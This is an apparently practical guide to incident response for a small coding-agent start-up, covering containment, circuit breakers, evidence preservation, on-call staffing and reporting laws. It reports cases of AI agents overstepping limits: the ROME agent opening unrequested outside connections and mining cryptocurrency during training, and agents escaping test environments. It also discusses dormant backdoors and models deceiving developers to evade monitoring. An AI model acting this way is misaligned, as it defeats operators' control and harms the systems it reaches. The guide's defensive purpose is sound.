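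Later frameworks are more specific about containment. CoSAI matches the action to the system's design: operators reset a model's memory if it has one, quarantine the documents that a search-based system draws on, or disable an agent's tools. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) rates systems on observability (how well operators can see what the system is doing) and controllability (how narrowly they can limit it). Operators who can limit a system but can't see what it is doing tend to shut down too much, because they can't tell which part is at fault. The institute advises operators to isolate the smallest affected part, through a separate control interface that keeps working when the system misbehaves. The Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre adds that containment should be reversible, which matters when responders are unsure what is wrong.

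*AIR* (2026) proposes building detection, containment and recovery into the agent's working loop. These built-in measures could act faster than any engineer, but they depend partly on how well the agent reasons, and badly written rules could protect too little or restrict too much. This approach is better used alongside a switch outside the agent than in place of one.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which examines malicious behaviour that lies dormant until triggered, raises the possibility that replacing the model will not end the incident, because the fault may sit in stored memories, start-up instructions or add-on tools. Responders should begin by revoking credentials, cutting outbound connections and making shared storage read-only, since these steps work even if nobody has found the fault.

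Official guidance on AI incident response lags behind. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon still described NIST's work in this area as a plan, with one workstream for each of their two categories of incident.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends different containment for accidents and for adversaries. For an accidental loss of control, such as a group of agents setting one another off faster than people can follow, the remedy is a circuit breaker, because the accident ends when something breaks the chain of events. The circuit breaker is an automatic cut-off, set in advance and easy to reset, like the rule that halts stock trading when prices fall too fast. An adversarial system works against attempts to control it and adapts to them, so people should authorise a series of increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the system is contained.

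The framework deals with catastrophes, and its two higher classes involve shutting down networks or power supplies. Only the lowest class, which is limited to a single facility, applies to Marram. Its breakers are automatic kill switches, sandboxes, limits on how fast a system may act on its own, and points where a person must approve the next step. For an adversarial system, the class also includes closer monitoring, targeted isolation and the use of another AI as a countermeasure, though a company of eight should not improvise an AI countermeasure.

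Escalating step by step also makes less sense for a small company. Governments need to act gradually because cutting off a network harms millions of people. Marram can completely isolate a test agent in a few minutes, losing perhaps a few hundred dollars of computing, and a gradual response would only give a hostile system more time. Marram can use the same fast stop in both cases and wait much longer to restart the agent if it seems to have worked against its operators.

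Three of Gruetzemacher's design rules apply to developers of any size. If the breaker fails, the system should end up disconnected. A system restarted after a stop should first run in a limited "safe mode" for diagnosis. The team should remove the threat before it lifts the containment, or the incident will start again.

Automatic triggers also go off by mistake. Suppose Marram's customers run 4,000 tasks a day and a breaker that detects mass deletions trips wrongly in one task out of 1,000, or four times a day. Customers will put up with this if each false alarm only pauses one task until the customer decides whether to continue, but if each one closed the service, Marram would be offline several times a day. O'Brien and colleagues advise a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for severe responses. Marram could pause one task after 20 unexpected deletions. It could close the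 service only if the breaker trips at five customers within ten minutes, since a bad update would cause such a cluster and unrelated false alarms almost never would.

### Freezing the evidence

Containment can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. When an engineer shuts down a rented server, the data in its memory is lost, and the data on its disk may be too. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, whereas the Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre puts stopping the harm first. Responders can usually do both if they cut the machine's connections and leave it running. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists the steps in a sensible order: revoking credentials, blocking outbound traffic, freezing queues of waiting tasks, and then taking a snapshot of the sandbox. If a customer's files are disappearing, though, responders should stop the loss without waiting for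 a copy to finish.

Once the harm has stopped, Marram saves the most perishable evidence first:

1. The memory, open connections and disk of the affected machine.
2. Any logs that are due for automatic deletion.
3. The full exchange: prompts, files and web pages that the agent read, its written reasoning, its raw outputs, and every tool call with its result.
4. The versions and settings of the model, its standing instructions, its tools and the software around it, with a log of recent changes.
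5. The model's weights and any stored memories, which are large but change slowly.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs for each component, since the fault may lie in a filter or in the code that passes commands to tools. For test runs, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also recommends logging what the grader (the program or model that scores the agent's work) received, the criteria it used and its decision.

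For each saved file, Marram records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It also writes down who has handled each copy and stores the copies where no agent can change or delete them.

Brennen's list of policy topics includes whether to watch a suspicious system (surveillance) or interrupt it (interdiction). Security teams sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed to learn who it is and what it wants. Marram should nearly always interrupt, because watching safely requires staff on duty around the clock.

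Responders also have to keep what they observed separate from how they interpret it. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports a case from the training of ROME, an AI agent model. A cloud firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team initially treated it as an ordinary security incident, caused by a misconfigured network rule or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the traffic without being asked to.

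The first explanation was reasonable, and the team could correct it because they had kept precise times from two independent sources. If they had recorded only "external compromise" and wiped the servers, they might never have found the cause. Marram's incident document should therefore have one column for observations and another for possible explanations. The model's written reasoning belongs in the first column, as a record of what the model wrote. That reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts, but as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes, it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

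Privacy limits how much of this Marram can keep. Its logs contain customers' source code and sometimes their passwords, so they are also a target for theft. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs them. It cites Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers have agreements that prevent the developer from storing anything, which may make a full investigation impossible.

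The Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre suggests storing prompts with personal details and secrets removed, or storing only a hash of each prompt with the time, user and model. An investigator can use a hash to check whether someone sent a particular known prompt, but can't recover an unknown prompt from it, so hashes are little help in finding a planted instruction. Marram might keep full text for 30 days and a bare list of commands for a year, with a button that suspends deletion for affected customers. If a customer discovers damage after 40 days, Marram could still see what the agent did, but not what it had read.

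### What the levers cannot reach

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions largely can't be enforced on them. The most Marram can do to contain its published model is to take it off the download page, which slows the spread of new copies.

Marram also depends on other companies to contain the system. If it loses access to its cloud account during an attack, it loses most of its own controls too, so it needs a second administrator login, stored offline, and an emergency telephone number for the provider. The agent enters customers' systems with keys that the customers issued and only they can revoke, so Marram should have instructions for revoking them ready to send.

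An earlier version of a model may also be faulty, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once if nobody knows whether the previous one is safe. Marram built every version on the same open-weight model, so a rollback would not remove a fault in that model. Nor would it remove a fault in the agent's stored memories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends rebuilding such memories from records of known origin and keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration.

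### A Saturday alert

Marram is testing a new version of its agent over a weekend. Forty copies work through practice tasks, each in its own sandbox, and the sandboxes may contact only Marram's own store of software packages. At 10:04 a.m. on Saturday, the engineer on call gets an alert on her phone that sandbox 17 has been exchanging data with an unknown outside server for two minutes.

By 10:07 she has blocked outbound traffic from all 40 sandboxes. Marram's stopping rule lets her do this without asking, and the choice is easy because no customer depends on the test. She leaves the machines running and checks from inside another sandbox that the block works. At 10:10 she freezes the queue so no new copies start, and takes a snapshot of sandbox 17.

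She calls both founders at 10:15. Nobody knows yet whether the agent, a software package or an intruder opened the connection, so she grades the incident at level 2. It is more than a near miss because the same way out may still be open elsewhere. The chief executive takes command and the head of engineering starts reading logs.

At 10:20 the engineer revokes the two keys that the sandboxes could reach. According to the key list, the company also needs one of them to publish new releases, and the chief executive agrees to go without releases for the weekend. Then the engineer suspends log deletion and copies the network records, prompts, tool calls and the grader's decisions to separate storage.

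By 10:35 the incident document has two columns. The first lists three events: the agent in sandbox 17 installed a package at 10:01:58, the sandbox connected to the server at 10:02:11, and it sent three megabytes. The second lists four possible explanations: the package routinely contacts its author's server, the agent was looking for help with its task, the package is malicious, or an intruder is using the sandbox. Nobody has written "the agent escaped", although in 2026 agents under test at several large developers broke into outside systems, as a later section describes.

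The founders now need to know whether customers are exposed. At 10:45 the head of engineering finds that the live product uses the same package store but different network rules, and that a week of traffic records shows no contact with the server. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a bad package, so the chief executive disables package installation for customers' agents and leaves everything else running. Some customers' tasks will fail until Marram turns installation back on.

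At 11:04 they still don't know what the three megabytes contained. Sandbox 17 held only practice code and the two keys. The keys no longer work, but somebody could have used them before 10:20. The head of engineering starts checking whether anyone did, and the chief executive schedules a noon call to decide whether to contact the server's owner. The test stays off for the weekend. If the cause takes three weeks to find, Marram can keep testing in sandboxes with no network connection, using packages that an engineer has checked and copied in by hand.

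## Keeping a small team ready between incidents

The Saturday response went well partly because the engineer's phone rang, her login was valid, and the key list was accurate. Arrangements like these stop working when nobody maintains them. People change their phone numbers, passwords expire, and a command that worked in March fails in June because somebody renamed a server.

### The chance that somebody answers

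Suppose each person at Marram has an 80% chance of answering a call within 15 minutes. With one person on call, one alarm in five goes unanswered in that time. With an alternate, the chance that both miss the call is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the chance that somebody answers is 96%. A third person raises this to 99.2%.

These figures apply when all three phones ring at once. If each person gets 15 minutes before the system tries the next, the third may not answer for 45 minutes. Marram rings the engineer on call first, the backup after five minutes and a founder after ten. This usually wakes only one person, and if all three are called, each has had 15 minutes to answer by minute 25.

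Ringing someone new is also better than ringing the same person again. In *Direct phone communication to primary care physician to plan discharge from hospital*, hospital doctors who phoned their patients' primary care doctors got through on 50% of first attempts, 48% of second attempts and 31% of third attempts. Someone who has missed two calls is probably busy or asleep and will miss the third too.

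The multiplication works only if people miss calls independently, and people who travel together can all be out of reach at once. A one-week company retreat in a valley with no signal would lower the yearly average chance that at least one of three people answers from 99.2% to 97.3%, more than tripling the share of missed alarms. Marram therefore needs a rule that at least two people on the list stay within reach during any company trip.

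Night-time can have the same effect. *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games* (Lamamri, David and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hospital department near Paris tested its alert system on its 44 doctors before the 2024 Olympics. More than 80% responded by day, but only 3% did at night, because their phones were on silent. At that rate, an alert to all eight people at Marram would reach somebody only 22% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because the hospital sent messages rather than ringing. Many phones can let chosen callers through a do-not-disturb setting, but Marram will only know that this works if somebody tests it by ringing at night.

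Even during the day, 0.8 may be optimistic. *Using an Automated System to Monitor Response to Calls from the Public* reports that the Massachusetts health department, which has two epidemiologists available around the clock, set a goal of responding to 60% of calls within 15 minutes. If each person at Marram has a 0.6 chance of responding instead of 0.8, the chance that at least one responds is 0.84 with two people and 0.936 with three.

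The company can measure its own figure with the method used in RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008). Researchers posing as doctors and nurses made 596 unannounced calls to 74 American health departments to report an urgent case of infectious disease. When they reached a professional, they explained that the call was a test. Only 31% of departments consistently connected them within 30 minutes, and nearly 40% had at least one call that never got through. Health departments exist partly to take such calls, so a start-up shouldn't assume that its own emergency number works. If Marram rings each of its eight people once a month, it will have 96 results after a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about eight percentage points.

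### A rota for eight people

Google's *Being On-Call* limits an engineer's time on call to 25%. Keeping two people on call at all times, in week-long shifts, therefore takes eight engineers. Only five people at Marram can repair the agent: the head of engineering and the four engineers. If they split these shifts equally, each would be on call two weeks in every five.

Anyone at Marram can be the backup, because the most urgent job is to stop the agent, and all staff may do that. With two people on duty each week, the year has 104 weeks of duty, or 13 for each of the eight staff, which is 25% of the year. The five technical staff share the 52 weeks of first-call duty and 13 of the backup weeks. The other three people take the remaining 39, so for three-quarters of the year the backup can stop a misbehaving agent but has to find another engineer to repair it.

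This rota has no slack. If one engineer leaves, each remaining engineer's share rises to 29%. *Manageable on call for companies without money printers*, a practitioner's post, warns that a response time of 15 minutes or less needs a large rota and mostly quiet weeks, since one or two departures can overload the people who remain and prompt them to look for other jobs.

Required response times also limit what people can do with their evenings while on call. Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018) observes that someone with 30 minutes to respond can go to dinner or the cinema with a laptop, while someone with five minutes is more or less tied to home or the office. Marram can ask whoever is on call to answer within 15 minutes, stopping the agent from a phone if necessary, and to be at a laptop within 30.

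On-call duty is tiring even when no calls come. According to *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners’ Sleep*, on-call workers sleep worse even on nights without calls, partly because they worry about missing one. For *The Relationship of On-Call Work with Fatigue*, Ziebertz, van Hooff and colleagues (2015) surveyed 157 Dutch on-call workers, about a fifth of them specialists such as engineers and IT staff. Fatigue was unrelated to hours on call or the number of calls, but it was higher among those who found it stressful not to know whether they would be called.

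The survey is only weak evidence that the length of the rota hardly matters at a company like Marram. It measured everything at one time, so tiredness may have made uncertainty harder to bear, rather than resulting from it. Half of the respondents were on call for 48 hours a month or less, whereas Marram's staff would average about 139 hours outside office time. A dependable backup may still help, because the first person on call then has less reason to lie awake listening for the phone.

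People also think badly just after waking. Kovac, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, report that the impairment lasted only minutes in some studies and up to two hours in others. It tends to be worse between 3 and 5 a.m. They suggest checklists, a second person to check critical steps, and a 30-minute wait before non-urgent work, though few studies have tested whether such measures prevent mistakes on the job. An engineer at Marram who has just woken up can stop the agent at once, because that is one simple action. For any other change to the live system, a colleague should read the command before she runs it.

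False alarms take up the same engineers' time. Google estimates that an average incident takes six hours of work, including the review and the repairs, so two in a week would take almost a third of an engineer's working time. Frequent unimportant alerts also make people pay less attention to serious ones, so at Marram only alerts for levels 1 and 2 ring at night. Engineers can also be on call too rarely. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely work on the live system discover what they have forgotten during an incident. Marram's engineers will easily meet that minimum.

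### Things that go out of date

A **runbook** is a short written procedure for one kind of incident or one containment measure. Crume and colleagues say that up-to-date instructions can speed up a response significantly, but only if the people on call know they exist. Even with a plan in place, staff can easily be left unprepared. In *When disaster strikes*, a survey of Norwegian emergency care centres, two-thirds of head doctors said they knew the plan for recalling staff, but only 36.5% said staff had been trained to carry it out.

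Marram's runbooks will go out of date whenever the product changes. The simplest defence is to have whoever changes a tool update its runbook in the same piece of work. The best test is to have someone who didn't write the runbook follow it, because the author fills in missing steps from memory without noticing.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to keep their plans on paper or offline and to include how teams will communicate without work email, according to the BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*. An intruder who controls Marram's accounts could lock staff out of the company chat or read what they write there. The backup channel should be a group on a different service, linked to personal phones. Lamamri and colleagues set up a group outside the hospital's systems partly for this reason. Such groups go out of date as staff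 change, because nobody adds new engineers or removes those who leave, even for a competitor.

Spare credentials can stop working for less obvious reasons. The password may still be right, for example, while the second login step sends a code to a former employee's phone. Marram keeps two sealed copies of its emergency login in different places. Any use of the login alerts everyone, so a thief can't use it unnoticed.

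CoSAI recommends keeping secure copies of models and embeddings (the numerical form in which a system stores documents for searching) and regularly testing that they can be restored. A backup job can fail for months before anyone notices. An intact copy can also be useless, for example if the saved model no longer works with the current version of the agent's tools.

Marram also has to decide what it would restore first. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written down how to recover*, complains that most continuity plans list who to call and where the backups are, but leave out which parts of the business to restore first and what the company does in the meantime. Marram might restore customer logins first, then the agent in read-only mode, then billing, and finally full service.

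### Agreements to make in advance

A lawyer new to Marram has to check for conflicts of interest, agree a fee and learn what a coding agent is before giving advice. A forensic firm (specialists who investigate intrusions) also needs a confidentiality agreement and access to the systems. This can take days, so Marram should do it beforehand. A **retainer** is a contract that secures this help in advance. Some firms charge an annual fee and promise to respond within a set time, while others charge nothing until they start work but don't promise that anyone will be available.

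Insurance policies need careful reading. A cyber policy may pay for damage caused by an intruder but not for damage Marram's own agent causes when there is no intruder, and in the first section's count of incidents, most AI failures had no attacker. Insurers may also expect prompt notice or require customers to use approved firms. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK government departments DSIT and the Home Office, found that 47% of UK businesses have some insurance against cyber risks. Only about half of those said they would tell their insurer about a breach.

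Marram needs a support contract with its cloud provider that covers nights, or nobody may answer the emergency number. CoSAI wants developers of base models to take responsibility for robustness, and companies that build on those models to handle filtering and incident detection. But Marram downloaded its base model for free and probably has no contract with the developer, so someone on its team has to watch the developer's public notices for faults.

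These agreements also become less reliable over time. The account manager leaves, the retainer lapses, or the product changes and the description Marram gave its insurer is no longer accurate.

### Nine topics on one page

Brennen lists nine topics that an AI incident policy should address. A one-page policy for an eight-person company can cover five of them fully and three in part, but the ninth needs its own runbook.

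| Topic | On the page? | What Marram writes |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Yes | Eight names with two phone numbers each, plus outside contacts |
| Who makes decisions | Yes | The order of command and the rule for stopping the agent |
| How to triage | Partly | The four severity levels, without the harder examples |
| How to reproduce and verify an incident | No | Where to find the runbook |
| Whether to watch or interrupt | Yes | "Interrupt, unless the commander and an outside investigator agree to wait" |
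| Chain of custody | Partly | "Copy before you wipe, and write down who has each copy" |
| Communications | Partly | Who speaks for the company and how to join the backup channel; draft messages are elsewhere |
| Who is accountable | Yes | The chief executive |
| Who revises the policy | Yes | One name and the date of the next revision |

Instructions for reproducing an incident won't fit because the steps depend on the model version, the tools and the number of test runs. Marram should add the order of recovery, which isn't among the nine topics. It can start from the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a public template. The city wrote it for government agencies, so a company would have to change the roles and much of the procedure.

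### The upkeep calendar

The hours below are estimates for Marram and count everyone's time.

| How often | Check | Hours each time |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Ring each person without warning (at night once a quarter) and correct the contact list | 1 |
| Monthly | Log in with the spare credentials and send a message on the backup channel | 0.5 |
| Monthly | Confirm that backups finished and restore one file | 0.5 |
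| Monthly | Go through the month's alerts and fix or remove the false ones | 1 |
| Quarterly | Restore the previous model on a test server, against the clock | 4 |
| Quarterly | Have an engineer follow two runbooks written by someone else | 3 |
| Quarterly | Update the list of models, the key list and the one-page plan, then print the plan | 3 |
| Quarterly | Ring the lawyer, forensic firm, insurer and cloud provider on the listed numbers | 2 |
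| Yearly | Compare contracts and insurance conditions with the plan | 6 |

This comes to 90 hours a year, excluding exercises, or about 0.6% of the working time of eight people. When an employee leaves, someone has to change the contact list, the rota and the spare credentials the same day rather than wait for the next scheduled check.

A busy team will be most tempted to skip the quarterly restore, since it takes half a day and usually works. But it is the only check that shows whether Marram can meet its 45-minute target for returning to an earlier model.

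### How many small firms prepare

The best figures on small firms come from Britain. DSIT and the Home Office surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, including 1,154 with fewer than ten employees and 507 with 10 to 49. Of all businesses, 25% had a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of those with fewer than ten employees, the group that would include Marram, and 76% of those with 250 or more. The information and communication sector did better than most, at 49%. Across all businesses, 45% had no plan, no assigned roles and no written guidance on whom to notify.

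The evidence on testing is thinner. It comes from 44 interviews with businesses, charities and educational institutions, which the survey's analysts don't treat as statistically representative. Most of these organisations had some kind of plan, often a passage in a staff handbook, but the plans were largely untested or incomplete. An interviewee at a large manufacturer said its untested plan "keeps me awake at night", and one small property firm had never tried the plan in its handbook.

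All of this concerns cyber incidents. The survey also covers AI, but from the perspective of firms that use it. Of the businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for managing its risks. *When an AI agent causes harm*, a guide by the vendor Roval AI, cites a finding by the accounting firm Grant Thornton that 20% of organisations have tested a response plan specific to AI. The figure is second-hand, and the guide presents it alongside answers from large enterprises. There appears to be no survey of AI start-ups, so it is unclear whether companies like Marram are better prepared than other small firms.

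### Whether a start-up can afford it

The 90 hours are affordable at $5,400, assuming $60 an hour, but the rota would cost much more. Great Circle reports that Google pays engineers a third of their normal rate for out-of-hours duty with a 30-minute response time, and two-thirds when the response time is five minutes. A week has 128 hours outside a 40-hour working week, so filling one place on the rota all year at the lower rate would cost about 2,200 hours' pay, which is more than a full-time salary.

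Marram could instead give the first-call engineer a day off after each week of duty, which would cost about $25,000 a year in working time. Google also offers time off as an alternative to cash. Upkeep and the rota together would then cost about $30,000 a year, or 2.5% of income if Marram earns $100,000 a month, excluding retainers and insurance.

The earlier example assumed $36,000 of damage in half an hour. If an alarm went unanswered from midnight to 8 a.m. and the damage continued at half that rate, the loss would be $288,000. Spending $30,000 a year on night cover would be worthwhile if it prevented a loss like this more than about once in ten years. Based on the British survey, an ordinary small firm could reasonably decide not to pay for night cover. Among businesses that had a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the costliest 5% of cases started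 at £4,000. These are firms' own estimates of their costs, mostly from phishing, so they may not apply to Marram, whose agent can change the code of 200 customers.

Free help can replace some of the paid work. The NCSC publishes *Cyber security advice for small to medium sized organisations*, yet only 1% of businesses in the British survey named the centre as a place they had looked for information or guidance. Public agencies can supply templates and advice, and sometimes help with an attack, but they won't repair Marram's agent if it fails overnight.

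Another start-up might help cover the night shifts. At Google, two related teams often act as backup for each other. Two small companies could do the same if they signed a confidentiality agreement and each gave the other a key that can only stop its agent. A partner who answers 80% of the time would cut Marram's missed alarms from 2.7% to about 0.5%, mainly because the partner wouldn't be at the same retreat. The arrangement is less useful if both companies rent from the same cloud provider, since one outage could keep both busy.

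An outside forensic firm brings skills that neither start-up has. Heaton reports that NCSC recommends calling in an approved response firm in the first hours or days, partly for reassurance. In the British survey, 16% of businesses said they would use one. For Marram, an agreement with no annual fee is probably the best start. Marram could pay for a guaranteed response time once a large customer requires it.

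If the company still can't staff night shifts, it can make the agent switch to read-only mode whenever a serious alarm goes unanswered for 15 minutes. Some customers will then lose a night of automatic edits because of a false alarm. This also won't stop harm that the monitors miss, so each customer should have a button that stops the agent in their account without contacting Marram.

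## Reporting deadlines and public statements

At noon on the Saturday of the alert, Marram's founders have to decide whom to tell. The new AI safety laws barely apply to a company like theirs, but they could have three days to report under older personal data rules and one day under a customer's contract.

### Laws that depend on training compute

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That much computing would take about 70 million hours on a rented processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A start-up with 30 staff and no sales could exceed the threshold with enough investors' money, but Marram could not.

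A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
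- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53 also requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The duty to report incidents applies to frontier developers of any revenue, as a California Assembly analysis of the bill confirms. But the fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to companies above the revenue threshold, so a small frontier developer that fails to report faces no fine under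 SB 53. Treating the duty as optional would still be unwise, because the act protects employees who handle these risks and report a violation, and they can sue a developer of any size that punishes them for it.

If Marram fine-tuned another company's very large model, the result might count as a frontier model, because the act counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. However, a frontier *developer* must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. Suppose Marram trained a model of 30 billion parameters on a billion tokens (fragments of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it would have used 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a 500,000th of the threshold. On the natural reading of the act, Marram would not be a frontier developer, though its lawyer should confirm this.

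New York and Illinois will soon set shorter deadlines. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under *Section 1422* (2026), published by the New York State Senate, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't gain time by putting off the decision. Illinois adopted the same 72-hour deadline in July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Reports there go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Both states keep California's compute and revenue thresholds and its 24-hour rule for danger to life. As of December 2026, only California's deadline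 is in force. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft gives the same date for incident reports in Illinois.

Reports to California and New York are short. They must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a brief plain description, and must state whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. Developers can amend a report later, so a company can file on time without knowing the cause. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests.

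### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets its compute line ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The act presumes that a general-purpose model above this line poses "systemic risk", and its provider must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns this into deadlines for companies that choose to sign it. They run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

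| Serious incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories then send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code covers theft of the weights even if nobody gets hurt, whereas SB 53 would not.

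The deadlines above are the same for companies of every size, although the AI Act requires reporting commitments in such codes to reflect differences in size and capacity. Smaller signatories can ask the AI Office for help and simpler ways to comply. Marram's main protection is that it is not a provider of such a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

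Other duties in the AI Act depend on what a system is for. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, mark exams or assess credit, must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and widespread harm. This applies regardless of revenue or compute, so a company of three could be covered. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses, so the dates in the original act may change. A coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, but a customer that builds a hiring tool with Marram's agent will usually be the provider of that tool and have to report incidents.

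### Personal data and contracts

Breach laws apply to Marram because it holds customers' code, which often contains personal data. For example, the change history may include programmers' names and email addresses, or a test database may have been copied from a real one.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides how and why to use personal data must notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, the company must tell them too. A company that only handles data on behalf of others must notify them without undue delay. Marram has the first role for its own customer accounts and the second for the code its agent reads. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but Marram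 should plan for 72 hours unless that change takes effect.

American states have their own breach laws, which usually cover fewer kinds of data. California's covers, for example, a name combined with a Social Security number, or a login with its password. Since January 2026, it has given companies 30 days to tell affected residents. A company that holds such data for somebody else must tell the data's owner immediately.

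| The duty depends on | Rule | Deadline | Marram? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ | SB 53; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | 15 days; 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if life is at risk | No |
| Training compute above 10²⁵ | EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days for signatories | No |
| Revenue above $500 million as well as compute | Published frameworks and risk summaries in the three states | None for incidents | No |
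| Use in a high-risk area | EU AI Act | Up to 15 days | Not for coding |
| Personal data | GDPR; state breach laws | 72 hours to a regulator under GDPR; 30 days to individuals in California | Yes |
| Contracts | Customers, insurer, cloud provider | As agreed | Yes |

### What may change

Congress could override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care. In December 2025 the White House directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would replace the states' rules, though Crowell & Moring doubt that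 an agency could do this without clear authority from Congress. On 18 November 2026 California's governor was still complaining that there was no meaningful federal oversight. A small frontier developer should therefore prepare for the state deadlines.

Those laws may also come to cover smaller developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. These are proposals, but SB 53 already requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Even if the definitions stay the same, more companies will meet them. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027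 and more than 200 by 2030.

### The Saturday clocks

At noon, Marram still doesn't know whether anyone used the two exposed keys, including the one for publishing releases, before the engineer revoked them. Suppose the largest customer's contract requires notice within 24 hours of any suspected threat to its data or software.

| Clock | At noon on Saturday | When it ends | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
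| Largest customer's contract | Running since 10:20, when the exposed release key came to light | 10:20 a.m. Sunday | What happened, what Marram has shut off, whether the customer must act |
| GDPR notice to a regulator | Not running | 72 hours after Marram is reasonably sure of a breach | Kinds of data, rough numbers of people and records, likely effects, measures taken, a contact |
| GDPR notice to customers whose data Marram handles | Not running | As soon as possible after Marram learns of a breach | Whose data, what was exposed, what Marram has done |
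| California notice to individuals | Not running | 30 days after discovery | What happened and when, kinds of data, what people can do |
| SB 53 | Does not apply | – | – |

If the head of engineering finds at 3 p.m. on Saturday that somebody used a key to read customers' support emails, the GDPR deadline is 72 hours later, at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. Only 14 of those hours are office hours, so Marram needs its lawyer's weekend number. GDPR lets companies send the details in stages and explain any delay. The incident document should record when Marram became aware of the breach and what it knew then, since a regulator may ask why the 72 hours didn't start at 10:04. The logs that the engineer saved are the evidence for both.

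The contract's reporting deadline is the most urgent. The chief executive should phone the customer on Saturday afternoon, well before that deadline, and then notify the insurer.

Even a frontier developer would probably not have to report this incident in California. Nobody was hurt, and an agent that contacts an outside server without deceiving its developer doesn't fit any of the four categories. The governor's recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments. The current definition would exclude any that involved neither injury nor deception of the developer, so regulators will learn little about near misses from mandatory reports alone.

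### Sharing without being obliged to

Marram could report the incident voluntarily. If a software package turns out to be malicious, the operators of the package store and other developers who install from it most need to know. A warning that names the package and the server may protect them within hours, and it needn't mention Marram's customers.

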